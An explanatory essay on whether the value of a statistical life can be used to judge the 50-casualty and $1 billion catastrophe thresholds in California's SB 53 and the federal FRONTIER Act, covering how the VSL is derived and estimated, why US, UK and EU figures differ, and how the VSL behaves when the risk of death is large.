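# Can the value of a statistical life be used to judge the casualty and damage thresholds in AI law?

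## What are the two numbers being compared?

Several AI laws and bills define a catastrophe by the number of people killed or seriously injured and the cost of the damage. California's *SB 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per person.

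Regulators already use another figure in dollars per person, the value of a statistical life (VSL), to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the VSL at $14.2 million.

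According to the objection, $20 million and $14.2 million measure different kinds of thing, though both are in dollars, so comparing them can't show whether lawmakers set the threshold in the wrong place.

### The thresholds in the laws

The State of California defined a "catastrophic risk", so the test applies before anything has gone wrong. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or else to more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

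- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes some risks regardless of their size. A developer does not have to count risks from information people can find elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, or harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

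The $20 million ratio is a figure per casualty rather than per death, because the definition counts a serious injury the same as a death. If, for illustration, a serious injury were a tenth as bad as a death, 50 injuries with no deaths would be equivalent to five deaths, and the ratio would rise to $200 million per death. "More than 50" means at least 51, which lowers the ratio only slightly, to $19.6 million. The casualty and damage tests are alternatives, and the definition has no provision for adding them together, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage meets neither.

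Other legislatures have moved in the same direction. New York amended its frontier AI statute, the RAISE Act, in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a frontier model safety bill, shortly before Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a discussion draft of the federal Great American AI Act. The draft included a clause restricting the states for three years.

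Obernolte then introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Trahan among its six sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, shows that it was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July 2026. The July text repeats California's casualty and damage tests almost word for word. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), shortens the casualty test to "50+", which would include exactly 50 casualties, but the bill requires "more than 50". The drafters changed the weapons clause, which now includes cyber weapons and depends on whether the model's help is publicly available.

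The FRONTIER Act also narrows the meaning of property. SB 53 covers "tangible or intangible property" without further limit, while the FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase but excludes loss of equity value. A large listed company can lose $1 billion of market value in a morning on bad news, so the exclusion may greatly affect how easily an incident reaches the damage threshold. It doesn't change the $20 million ratio, which suggests that the ratio does not capture much of what the threshold does.

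Trahan has since revised the bill. Her office released a summary on 19 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of three serious federal proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's definition could well remain in force alongside a federal one.

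### What the definition triggers

When a risk meets California's definition, the consequences are mostly duties to assess, write down and disclose. The definition doesn't require anyone to pay $20 million, or any other sum, per victim.

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 53, such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the capability thresholds the company uses, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company must review the framework every year and send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, by default every three months.

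Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations carry civil penalties.

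The number 50 mainly determines which dangers a company has to analyse and describe in public. The statute also counts any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury as a critical safety incident, so one injured person can be enough to trigger a report. The threshold of 50 is therefore not evidence that California's legislators regarded 49 deaths as unimportant.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has similar duties and adds a yearly independent audit. Licensed outside organisations would also assess whether the very largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The text defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and magnitude of each. A price on risk might be useful here, because an assessor who took that definition literally would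 need some way to weigh possible deaths against economic gains. The definition contains no rate for doing so, and neither number in the catastrophe threshold is an obvious substitute.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people use a badly lit road, and new lamps would cut each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Each person's willingness to pay, the most they would give up to obtain a stated reduction in risk, is $142 for this reduction. Together they would pay up to $14.2 million, and the expected number of deaths would fall by one (100,000 × 1/100,000). The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $14.2 million. Dividing one person's $142 by 1/100,000 gives the same result.

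A "statistical life" is that one expected death, spread as small risks over many people, none of whom is known in advance to be the victim. "Expected" means on average, so if the risks are independent, the lamps have about a 37% chance of saving nobody and some chance of saving two or three people. No one in the example considered a sum larger than $142, so no one put a price of $14.2 million on a life, their own or anyone else's.

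Officials multiply the value of a statistical life by the number of deaths a measure is expected to prevent. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. If a road programme would prevent three deaths on average, an analyst there credits it with $42.6 million of benefit and compares that with the cost. The department has issued guidance on valuing deaths and injuries since 1993. It overhauled its method in 2013, and analysts now update the result for inflation and growth in real incomes. The $13 million that people often quote is out of date. The figure was $13.2 million for 2023 and $13.7 million for 2024. British and European governments use much lower values.

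The department's VSL has grown by about 3.5% a year from $9.1 million in 2012, but the $1 billion in the AI laws has no similar adjustment. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not its definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the $1 billion figure. The July FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, partly to account for inflation, but not the $1 billion. If the VSL keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach $20 million in about 2035. That would close the apparent gap between the two figures even if legislators' views on AI and the worth of a life stayed the same.

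### Why the comparison is tempting

There is still some reason to compare them. Both figures are in dollars per person, and both come from public authorities trying to protect people from harm. When one government appears to use $14.2 million in one place and $20 million in another, it is natural to suspect that someone has been careless.

The suspicion rests on a reasonable principle, that government should be consistent in what it spends to prevent a death. Suppose one agency spends $20 million for each death it prevents, while another turns down projects that would prevent a death for $10 million. Moving money from the first agency to the second would save more lives for the same budget. This is one of the main reasons to have a standard VSL, and an outlying figure of $20 million looks like the kind of inconsistency a standard should help to identify.

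The gap can also look like a drafting error. At $14.2 million each, 50 deaths come to $710 million. A reader who took the VSL as the correct rate would expect legislators to pair 50 deaths with $710 million of damage, or $1 billion with about 70 deaths. A cyberattack that destroys $900 million of property falls below California's threshold, while an incident with 51 deaths, valued at $724 million using the VSL, falls above it. That reader would conclude that legislators gave too much weight to deaths or too little to property.

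But the principle of consistency concerns choices in which someone gives up money for safety. It applies to the AI thresholds only if they commit someone to trading money for safety at $20 million a life, and the duties above don't obviously do that.

### The charge of category error

An invented example illustrates the charge. An airline wants to recognise frequent flyers and big spenders, so it picks a round number for each and gives gold status to customers who take 50 flights in a year or spend $10,000. Dividing the spending threshold by the flight threshold gives $200 a flight. That figure is in the same unit as a ticket price, but it isn't the price of a ticket or what the airline or any passenger thinks a flight is worth. A critic who said the scheme overvalues flights by 40% because the average fare is $142 would have misunderstood what the thresholds are for.

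VSL calculations and the AI thresholds also depend on different facts. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an incident that kills 100 people amounts to 0.1 expected deaths, valued at $1.42 million using the VSL. Under SB 53 the same danger is a catastrophic risk if it is foreseeable and material and arises in one of the listed ways. If a product is certain to kill 40 people in separate accidents, those deaths are valued at $568 million, 400 times as much, but the product is far below California's casualty threshold because the threshold counts the people harmed in a single incident. A VSL calculation multiplies deaths by their probability, while the threshold's only condition on probability is the loose word "material".

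Several more specific objections share this name, and they may differ considerably in strength. One is that people reveal the VSL through choices about tiny risks, whereas an AI disaster might expose them to large ones. Another is that the VSL concerns anonymous victims, while the 50 people killed in a disaster can be identified. A third is that 50 deaths at once might be worse than 50 separate deaths, in which case no figure for single deaths could settle how bad a catastrophe is. The last is that the ratio between the threshold's two cut-offs is an exchange rate only if someone means to give the two sides equal weight.

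The airline example also shows why the ratio might have some use. If the average fare were $2,000, customers would reach gold status through spending after five flights, and the 50-flight rule would almost never matter. Comparing the ratio of $200 per flight with the average fare would reveal this, because the fare measures how much customers typically spend per flight. The counterpart for an AI law would be the amount of property damage that typically accompanies each casualty in a disaster, which differs from what people will pay to make a road slightly safer.

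## How is the value of a statistical life worked out, and why do the US, UK and EU figures differ?

Economists derive a single formula for the VSL from a standard theory of choice under risk, then estimate its value from the jobs and products people choose or from their answers to survey questions. The estimates run from less than $1 million to more than $30 million, so every official figure depends on a decision about which studies to trust. The $20 million threshold ratio looks very high compared with some of these figures and unremarkable compared with others.

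### The formula

Suppose a person has wealth w and a probability p of dying this year. Their utility, which measures how good an outcome is in their own eyes, is u(w) if they survive and v(w) if they die and leave the wealth behind. Martin and Pindyck (2020) point out in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that v need not be zero, partly because people leave money to their children and others.

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability:

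EU = (1 − p)·u(w) + p·v(w)

Suppose the risk rises by a tiny amount, dp. That much probability moves from surviving to dying, so expected utility falls by (u(w) − v(w))·dp. Now give the person a small sum, dw, to make up for it. Write u′(w) for the utility of one more dollar if they survive and v′(w) for the utility of one more dollar if they die. The sum raises expected utility by ((1 − p)·u′(w) + p·v′(w))·dw. The person is exactly as well off as before when the gain equals the loss:

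((1 − p)·u′(w) + p·v′(w))·dw = (u(w) − v(w))·dp

Dividing through gives the number of dollars per unit of risk, which is the VSL:

VSL = dw/dp = (u(w) − v(w)) / ((1 − p)·u′(w) + p·v′(w))

The numerator is how much better it is for the person to live than to die, measured in utility. The denominator is how much utility an extra dollar gives them, averaged over the two outcomes. Utility has no natural unit, but whichever unit is used cancels in the division, leaving a value in dollars.

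A person's VSL can therefore be high because their life is very good or because an extra dollar matters little to them. Poor people generally have a lower VSL than rich people, largely because each dollar matters more to them. Their lower VSL doesn't necessarily mean that they value being alive any less.

An invented example puts numbers on this. Someone has lifetime wealth of $2 million, faces a 1-in-10,000 risk and cares nothing about bequests, so v and v′ are both zero. Their utility is wealth to the power 0.2, a curve that flattens as wealth rises. At $2 million their utility is about 18.2, and one more dollar adds about 0.0000018. Dividing the first number by the second gives a VSL of about $10 million, or five times the person's wealth. (Martin and Pindyck report that estimates are typically 3 to 10 times average lifetime income or consumption.)

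This person would pay about $1,000 to remove the 1-in-10,000 risk. They could never pay $10 million, because they have only $2 million. The $10 million is the slope at one point, which is the rate at which they would trade money for risk given their present wealth and risk. Both w and p appear in the formula, so a change in either changes the slope. Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, therefore call it a "local tradeoff rate", and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns that it isn't what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death.

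The power of 0.2 was an arbitrary choice, and we can't find a better one by watching how people ordinarily spend and save. If we add a positive constant to u, the person makes the same choices about money while alive, but the gap in utility between living and dying grows, and so does the VSL. Economists therefore need to observe choices in which the risk of death varies.

### Estimates from wages

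Most of the evidence behind US figures comes from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one is more dangerous, employers should have to pay more to fill the dangerous one. Kniesner and Viscusi give an example in which workers need an extra $1,000 a year to accept one more death per 10,000 workers, which implies a VSL of $10 million. This measures willingness to accept, the least a person would take to bear a given increase in risk. For a very small change in risk, the formula gives the same rate whether the person is paying to reduce the risk or being paid to accept more of it.

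Real jobs are never alike except for the danger, so economists use a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They relate the logarithm of each worker's wage to the death rate in that worker's industry and occupation. They also include age, education, the risk of non-fatal injury and other things that affect pay. The coefficient on the death rate is the proportional rise in pay for one more death per 100,000 workers a year, and the VSL follows from it:

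VSL = coefficient × hourly wage × 2,000 hours × 100,000

A full-time worker on $35 an hour earns $70,000 a year. If the coefficient is 0.002, the worker earns an extra $140 a year for the added risk, and the VSL is $14 million. If the coefficient is 0.001, the VSL is $7 million. A difference of 0.1% of pay therefore halves the VSL, and pay varies by far more than that for reasons that no dataset records.

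The risks in these data are small, on the order of 1 in 10,000 a year, and were very hard to measure until the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 1992. For the census, the Bureau counts every death at work, confirms each one from several sources and records the worker's industry and occupation. Earlier studies often used cruder risk measures.

Even with better data, someone has to choose among the studies. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) describes how officials made the choice in 2013 that still underlies the department's figure. They found 15 wage studies that used the census and kept nine, whose estimates averaged $9.14 million in 2012 dollars. They dropped two, at $21.65 million and $36.17 million, as implausibly high, and four for technical reasons or because they covered only particular groups.

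Including the two excluded high estimates would raise the average by 39%, to about $12.7 million. The same increase applied to today's $14.2 million gives just under $20 million, almost exactly the threshold ratio in AI law. The department had reasons for leaving them out. One relied only on industry-level risks, and its author acknowledged that the estimates were very high. Still, a reader who takes the gap between $14.2 million and $20 million as a sign of careless drafting is relying on the department's judgement about two papers.

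Some critics reject the wage evidence altogether. Gelman (2026), in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, agrees with the economist Peter Dorman that there is no evidence that workers demand higher pay for deadlier jobs. Workers may not know the risks, be in denial about them, or have no better job to go to. Dangerous jobs also tend to be unpleasant in other ways, so extra pay might compensate for cold, dirt or exhaustion.

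The objection is strong against regressions on survey data with a few control variables, which many of the older studies were. Later researchers looked for changes in risk that had nothing to do with the workers. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) cites one such study, in which Lee and Taylor used federal safety inspections that officials had assigned to workplaces at random. Because the assignment was random, the resulting differences in risk shouldn't reflect workers' skill or bargaining power. Lee and Taylor put the VSL at $8.5 million to $10.6 million in 2019 dollars. Rohlfs and colleagues used changes in airbag regulation, which don't involve wages, and reached median estimates of $10.6 million to $13.0 million.

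When readers of Gelman's post raised research of this kind, Dorman replied that data consistent with a mechanism don't establish it, and that he would want to see how the pay premium varies between workplaces. His request seems fair, though it has more to do with whether one average can represent everyone than with whether the premium exists.

Greenberg and colleagues' study shows how much estimates of the value of a statistical life can vary. They examined 430,000 US soldiers deciding whether to re-enlist after finishing a first term between 2002 and 2010. The army offered lump-sum bonuses that differed by occupation and changed abruptly, without negotiation. The risk also changed, as the period ran from peacetime to the height of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. For infantrymen, the chance of dying over four years rose from 3.5 per 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 per 1,000 in 2007. The 2007 figure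 equals about 60 deaths per 10,000 a year, far above the risk in most civilian jobs.

An extra $1,000 of bonus raised the re-enlistment rate by 0.46 percentage points, and an extra death per 1,000 soldiers lowered it by about 0.26 points. Offsetting one extra death per 1,000 therefore took about $565 per soldier (0.26/0.46 × $1,000), which implies a VSL of $565,000. Across many versions of the analysis, the average VSL was generally between $500,000 and $900,000 in 2019 dollars, less than a tenth of typical civilian estimates.

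Soldiers earned only about $30,000 a year, and people who mind danger less are more likely to join an army. The same sorting happened within the army. At a four-year risk of 8 per 1,000, men in combat occupations had a VSL of $370,000, compared with $2.8 million for men in other occupations. For combat soldiers, the VSL also rose with the risk, from $180,000 at 1 per 1,000 to $2.02 million at 24 per 1,000. The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for risk, and that rate can change with the level of risk.

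Pooling many studies gives a steadier estimate. Kniesner and Viscusi describe 1,025 estimates from 68 publications, with a mean of $12.0 million and a median of $9.7 million in 2015 dollars. Researchers and journals may prefer results that look reasonable. Correcting for this lowers many estimates substantially but makes little difference to those that use the census of workplace deaths, which come to just under $10 million after correction.

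### Estimates from surveys

The alternative is to ask people what they would pay to cut their own risk of death by a stated amount, then scale up the average answer as in the road lamp example.

Surveys can cover retired people, children's risks, and illnesses that no employer pays anyone to bear. The researcher can also state the risk exactly, whereas an economist studying wages has to assume that workers know it. But nobody in a survey actually pays, and people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. The Department of Transportation's officials note that survey answers have not consistently risen in proportion to the risk. If someone offers $100 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and also $100 to cut it by 3 in 100,000, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second about $3.3 million.

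In the late 1990s Trevor Carthy and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty in the research behind the UK figure. They interviewed 167 people in two stages, without asking them to price a tiny risk. They first asked what people would pay for a quick and complete cure for a particular road injury, and what compensation would make up for suffering it. They then asked people to choose between treatments for an injury, one of which offered a better recovery if it worked but carried a chance of death.

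The team then combined the two answers. In simplified form, someone who would pay £10,000 to avoid an injury, and would accept at most a 1-in-100 risk of death to avoid it, has a value of £1 million per expected death (£10,000 ÷ 1/100). The results suggested a value of around £1 million at the prices of the time. With this method people don't have to judge tiny probabilities, but errors in the two answers compound. If the same person would accept only a 1-in-200 risk, the value would be £2 million.

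The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025) contains the largest collection of both kinds of evidence. It gathers more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries and bases its main results on about 2,400 of them, dating from 2009 to 2023. The mean estimate was about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and between $7.1 million and $8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries.

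### The official figures

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updates its figure every year. The current edition, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), gives a central value of $14.1 million, a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million, all in 2025 dollars. These values are based on a literature review that produced a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars. HHS took the midpoint, $9.0 million, as its central estimate, and has since raised all three numbers by about 55% for inflation and growth in real earnings. The previous edition, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (Kearsley, 2025), gave a central value of $13.6 million in 2024 dollars.

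The HHS and Department of Transportation figures are within $100,000 of each other, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both agencies started from about $9 million just over a decade ago and made similar adjustments. The HHS range is a better guide to how uncertain the value is.

The EPA's figure was $11.0 million in 2021 dollars. It derives from 21 wage studies and five surveys dating from 1974 to 1991. British officials use the term "value of a prevented fatality", which the transport ministry puts at about £2 million in prices from around 2020. The European Commission's 2019 handbook on the external costs of transport uses about €3.6 million in 2016 prices, a figure taken from the OECD's previous review.

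The table compares the $20 million ratio with each figure, using exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro. The comparison does not account for serious injuries, which the AI thresholds count along with deaths.

| Authority | Official figure | Price year | Main evidence | $20 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 | Average of nine wage studies | 1.4 |
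| HHS, central value | $14.1 million | 2025 | Midpoint of a range from a literature review | 1.4 |
| HHS, low value | $6.6 million | 2025 | Bottom of that range | 3.0 |
| HHS, high value | $21.5 million | 2025 | Top of that range | 0.9 |
| EPA | $11.0 million | 2021 | 26 older studies, mostly of wages | 1.8 |
| UK transport ministry | About £2 million ($2.6 million) | About 2020 | British surveys from the 1990s | About 8 |
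| European Commission, transport | About €3.6 million ($4.1 million) | 2016 | Surveys pooled by the OECD in 2012 | About 5 |

Whether a law seems to weigh deaths too heavily or too lightly against property depends on which VSL is used. At the British figure, $1 billion corresponds to about 385 deaths, so a law that pairs $1 billion with 50 deaths seems to weigh deaths very heavily. At the HHS high value, $1 billion corresponds to about 47 deaths, so the same law seems to weigh deaths slightly too lightly. Anyone who uses the VSL alone to argue that the law's $20 million per death is too high or too low must first defend the choice of one row in the table.

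Some of the differences arise only because the figures use prices from different years. US consumer prices rose by about 19% between 2021 and 2025, so the EPA's $11.0 million is about $13 million in 2025 dollars and the multiple falls from 1.8 to 1.5. Euro-area prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2016, which would lower the European multiple from about 5 to about 4 and leave most of the transatlantic gap in place.

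### Why the gaps are so wide

Income is the obvious explanation for the differences. OECD analysts describe it as perhaps the most important influence on the VSL, and they recommend adjusting a figure from one group of countries in proportion to GDP per head when applying it to another country. How strongly the VSL responds to income is uncertain. Economists measure this by the income elasticity, the percentage rise in the VSL when income rises by 1%. HHS assumes an elasticity of 1.0. Kniesner and Viscusi report estimates of 0.55 within the United States and 1.1 elsewhere, with other methods giving estimates above 1.4.

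Those numbers can be used to test roughly whether income explains the gap between the US and British figures. British income per head is about 70% of the US level after adjusting for prices. Starting from the US figure of $14.2 million, the predicted British VSL is about $11.7 million with an elasticity of 0.55, $9.9 million with 1.0 and $9.6 million with 1.1. The official British figure is about $2.6 million, less than a fifth of the US one, so lower incomes can explain only part of the gap.

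A better explanation is that the US figures come mainly from wages, while the British and European ones come from surveys. The direction of the gap is a little surprising. People who take dangerous jobs, like the soldiers, probably mind risk less than average, so one might expect wage studies to give lower figures. Either the surveys understate what people would really pay, or the wage studies attribute to danger some pay that compensates for other things. Dorman's criticism would suggest the second, but people's trouble with tiny probabilities makes the first possible too. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

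The age of the studies also matters, because officials tend to update an old result for prices and incomes without re-examining the evidence. The OECD's 2012 review used only survey studies published between 1970 and 2008. Its analysts have now added wage and product studies and newer data, and their averages for rich countries are well above the European Commission's figure. They caution that the two reviews are not directly comparable, but the Commission's transport figure would probably rise considerably if officials rebuilt it on the new review.

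Something similar happened in the US. In 2008 the Department of Transportation drew on five publications, four of which pooled many older studies, and arrived at $5.8 million for 2007. In 2013 an expert panel advised it to rely only on recent wage studies that used the census of workplace deaths, and the figure for 2012 became $9.1 million. This was a 57% rise, while consumer prices rose by about 11%. The figure rose mainly because officials had changed their minds about which research was credible, as American attitudes to danger hadn't changed nearly that much in five years.

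### Changes at US agencies in 2025 and 2026

The first of two recent changes in how agencies use the VSL concerns children. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, issued guidance for valuing deaths of under-18s at twice the adult rate, or $26 million rather than $13 million. Analysts would use the higher value in sensitivity analyses, which test how far a result depends on its assumptions.

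The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life*, published on 24 February 2026, ended the policy. The commission has gone back to a single value for all ages, adjusted for inflation and other economic factors.

The commission mainly argued that the evidence was thin. Doubling the value for children relied on four survey studies, two of them from outside the United States, with respondents such as parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. The studies covered deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning, but not from dangerous products. Some of the differences between children and adults were not statistically significant. The commission also objected that a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday, that other agencies use one value for everybody, and that courts might strike down rules that relied on an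 untested method. It cited a 2025 executive order that brings independent agencies under White House guidance.

The criticism of the evidence seems right. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the research the commission had relied on, told it before the guidance became final that the ratio was uncertain. But the withdrawal notice cites a median US estimate of about $7 million without giving a price year. That figure comes from a 2003 review and is in 2000 dollars, so it is well below what the same evidence would imply today.

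In 2002 and 2003, the EPA used a 1985 British survey to cut the VSL by 37% for people over 65 in its analysis of an air pollution proposal. According to Kniesner and Viscusi, the agency abandoned the adjustment after groups representing older people protested. Wage data show a different pattern. In one study, the VSL peaked at age 46 and was still 50% higher at 62 than at 18. The research doesn't show that everyone's willingness to pay is the same, so using a single value for all ages is partly a decision about fairness.

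The commission's reversal shows that the value used to judge the AI thresholds can change. Under the 2024 guidance, the $20 million ratio was 1.5 times the value for an adult and 0.8 times the value for a child. The deaths of 50 children would have been valued at $1.3 billion, above the damage threshold, and the deaths of 50 adults at $650 million, below it.

The second change came in January 2026, when EPA (2026) announced, in the economic analysis for a rule on gas-fired turbines, that it would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution. It will still estimate the tonnes of pollution. Officials argued that earlier analyses had given the public a false sense of precision, and said they would return to dollar values once they had enough confidence in the modelling.

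The EPA did not change its VSL. A newspaper article that Gelman quotes described the agency's value for a life as now "effectively zero dollars", which is misleading as a description of the VSL. Most of the uncertainties the agency listed concern how many deaths the pollution causes, though it also listed the valuation of deaths. An agency spokesperson told Planet Detroit that not putting a dollar figure on health effects is different from ignoring them.

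However, a benefit with no dollar figure counts as zero in a cost-benefit total. This is the central complaint of Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. They add that the costs of regulation are uncertain too, yet the agency still reports those in dollars. For decades, its analysts had handled uncertainty about health with ranges and sensitivity tests, which outside scientific panels reviewed and supported. The amounts at stake are large. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it expected to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and produce up to $46 billion of net health benefits in 2032.

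The turbine rule shows the effect on a smaller scale. The EPA estimates that it will save industry between $33.8 million and $87.0 million in total from 2025 to 2032, using a 3% discount rate. Under the rule, some turbines will emit less nitrogen oxide and some large, efficient ones will emit more. At $11.0 million per expected death, a net increase of three to eight deaths would cancel the saving, and a net decrease of the same size would double it. Readers can't tell from the published totals which is closer to the truth.

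## Does the value hold when the risk of death is large?

The VSL is the slope of a curve at one point, so it predicts well only near that point. The wage studies behind the US figures mostly measure it at risks of around 1 in 10,000 a year. One objection to comparing it with the AI thresholds is that a disaster might expose people to much larger risks. How much that matters depends on how sharply the curve bends and how much risk each person faces in a disaster with 50 deaths.

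### One person at five levels of risk

Take someone with wealth w of $7.1 million, whose utility is √w if they live and zero if they die. When their risk of death is close to zero, the formula for the VSL gives 2w, or $14.2 million. (Few people have $7.1 million, but this amount makes the VSL match the Department of Transportation's figure.)

Suppose this person faces a risk p and can pay to remove it completely. The most they would pay, m, leaves them exactly as well off as before:

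√(w − m) = (1 − p)√w

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives:

m = w(2p − p²)

Multiplying the risk by the VSL gives a payment of 2pw, which is too high by p²w. The error is seven cents of the predicted $1,420 when the risk is 1 in 10,000, but almost $1.8 million of the predicted $7.1 million when the risk is 1 in 2.

Now suppose someone offers the person money to take on the risk. The least they would accept, a, satisfies:

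(1 − p)√(w + a) = √w, so a = w/(1 − p)² − w

| Risk of death | Amount the VSL predicts | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,420 | $1,420 | $1,420 |
| 1 in 100 | $142,000 | $141,000 | $144,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.42 million | $1.35 million | $1.67 million |
| 1 in 2 | $7.1 million | $5.3 million | $21.3 million |
| Certain death | $14.2 million | $7.1 million | No sum is enough |

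The figures in the two columns on the right diverge because wealth limits what a person can pay but not what they can demand. Each dollar they pay leaves them poorer, so giving up the next one is a greater loss. When they are paid to accept the risk instead, each extra dollar does them less good, and they are less likely to be alive to enjoy it.

In this example, the VSL is still accurate to within about 2% at a risk of 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the risk in a typical wage study. The VSL loses accuracy faster as the risk grows for people whose VSL is a larger multiple of their wealth. The person in the previous section with $2 million and a VSL of $10 million would pay about $98,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk, compared with the $100,000 implied by their VSL. They would pay $1.9 million to remove a 1-in-2 risk, compared with an implied $5 million.

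### The price of avoiding certain death

Economists can't observe many people paying to avoid certain death, so they have to use a model to estimate how much people would pay. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2022) did this in *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic and at Gunpoint*, using US survey data on nearly 8,000 people. They estimated an average VSL of $4.98 million and an average "gunpoint value", the most a person would pay to avoid certain, immediate death, of $251,000. The gunpoint value is close to the average person's human capital of $300,000, which is the present value of their future earnings minus the cost of maintaining their health.

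The VSL is therefore about 20 times the gunpoint value, compared with only twice in the example above. A straight line with a slope of $4.98 million per expected death reaches the gunpoint value of $251,000 at a risk of about 5%. On these averages, the line implies that someone would pay more to remove a 6% risk of death than to avoid being shot. Actual willingness to pay must therefore fall below the line at risks well below that.

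The dollar amounts are much less certain than the ratio between them. An earlier version, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2018), estimated the VSL at $8.35 million and the gunpoint value at $447,000. Both estimates fell by about 40% before publication, but the ratio only rose from 18.7 to 19.8. In the model, the ratio is one divided by the share of an extra dollar of wealth that people consume, which was 5.36% in the earlier version. Both ratios come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

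The estimates also vary a lot between people. *Reconciling the human capital and willingness-to-pay approaches* (2022), an economics lecturer's commentary on the study, quotes a range of $57,000 to $651,000 for the gunpoint value, which rises with health and wealth. The lecturer observes that people facing certain death are severely limited in what they can pay. A gunpoint value of $251,000 mostly reflects someone's resources, so it would be odd to read it as showing that their life matters less than the VSL suggests.

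Hugonnier and colleagues conclude that the VSL is the right tool for policies that change risk slightly for many people, and that extrapolating it to a whole life is a mistake. They would use the gunpoint or human capital value for terminal care decisions and wrongful-death lawsuits.

### Why a high risk can also raise the figure

So far the VSL has overstated what people would pay, but it can also understate it. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call the reason the "dead-anyway" effect. Someone who will probably die soon has little use for their money, so they will pay more for a slightly better chance of living. In the formula, a high p shrinks the denominator and raises the VSL. If the person with $7.1 million already faces a 50% risk, they would pay about $2,840 to lower it by 1 in 10,000, twice what they would pay if they were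 otherwise safe.

The "high-payment" effect works in the opposite direction. A person becomes poorer as they pay for a large reduction in risk, which is why the payments in the table are lower than predicted.

Russian roulette shows both effects. Removing one bullet from a six-chamber gun always cuts the risk of death by 1 in 6, a reduction worth $2.4 million according to the VSL. If the gun holds only one bullet, the person in the example would pay $2.2 million to remove it. If it holds four, they would pay $3.9 million to remove one, even though they would still have a 50% chance of dying. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that most people think removing the only bullet is worth more.

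This makes it hard to say in general whether the VSL is too high or too low for large risks. The answer depends on how much danger a person already faces and how much of it they can remove. Pratt and Zeckhauser give an example with 100 people and one expected death. When a safety measure removes a quarter of the danger, the total payment is highest if all 100 people share the risk equally, because no one has to pay much. When the measure removes only a tenth, the total is highest if one person bears all the risk.

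They don't think a government should spend according to the dead-anyway effect. A dying person spends freely because money has lost its value to them, but public money comes from everyone and keeps its value. They propose asking what people would choose before they knew their own wealth or level of risk, which removes the effect. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) argues instead that the explanation for the effect assumes people can't buy annuities or life insurance. If they could, they could trade money they would leave at death for money to spend while alive, or the reverse, so the two would be closer in value.

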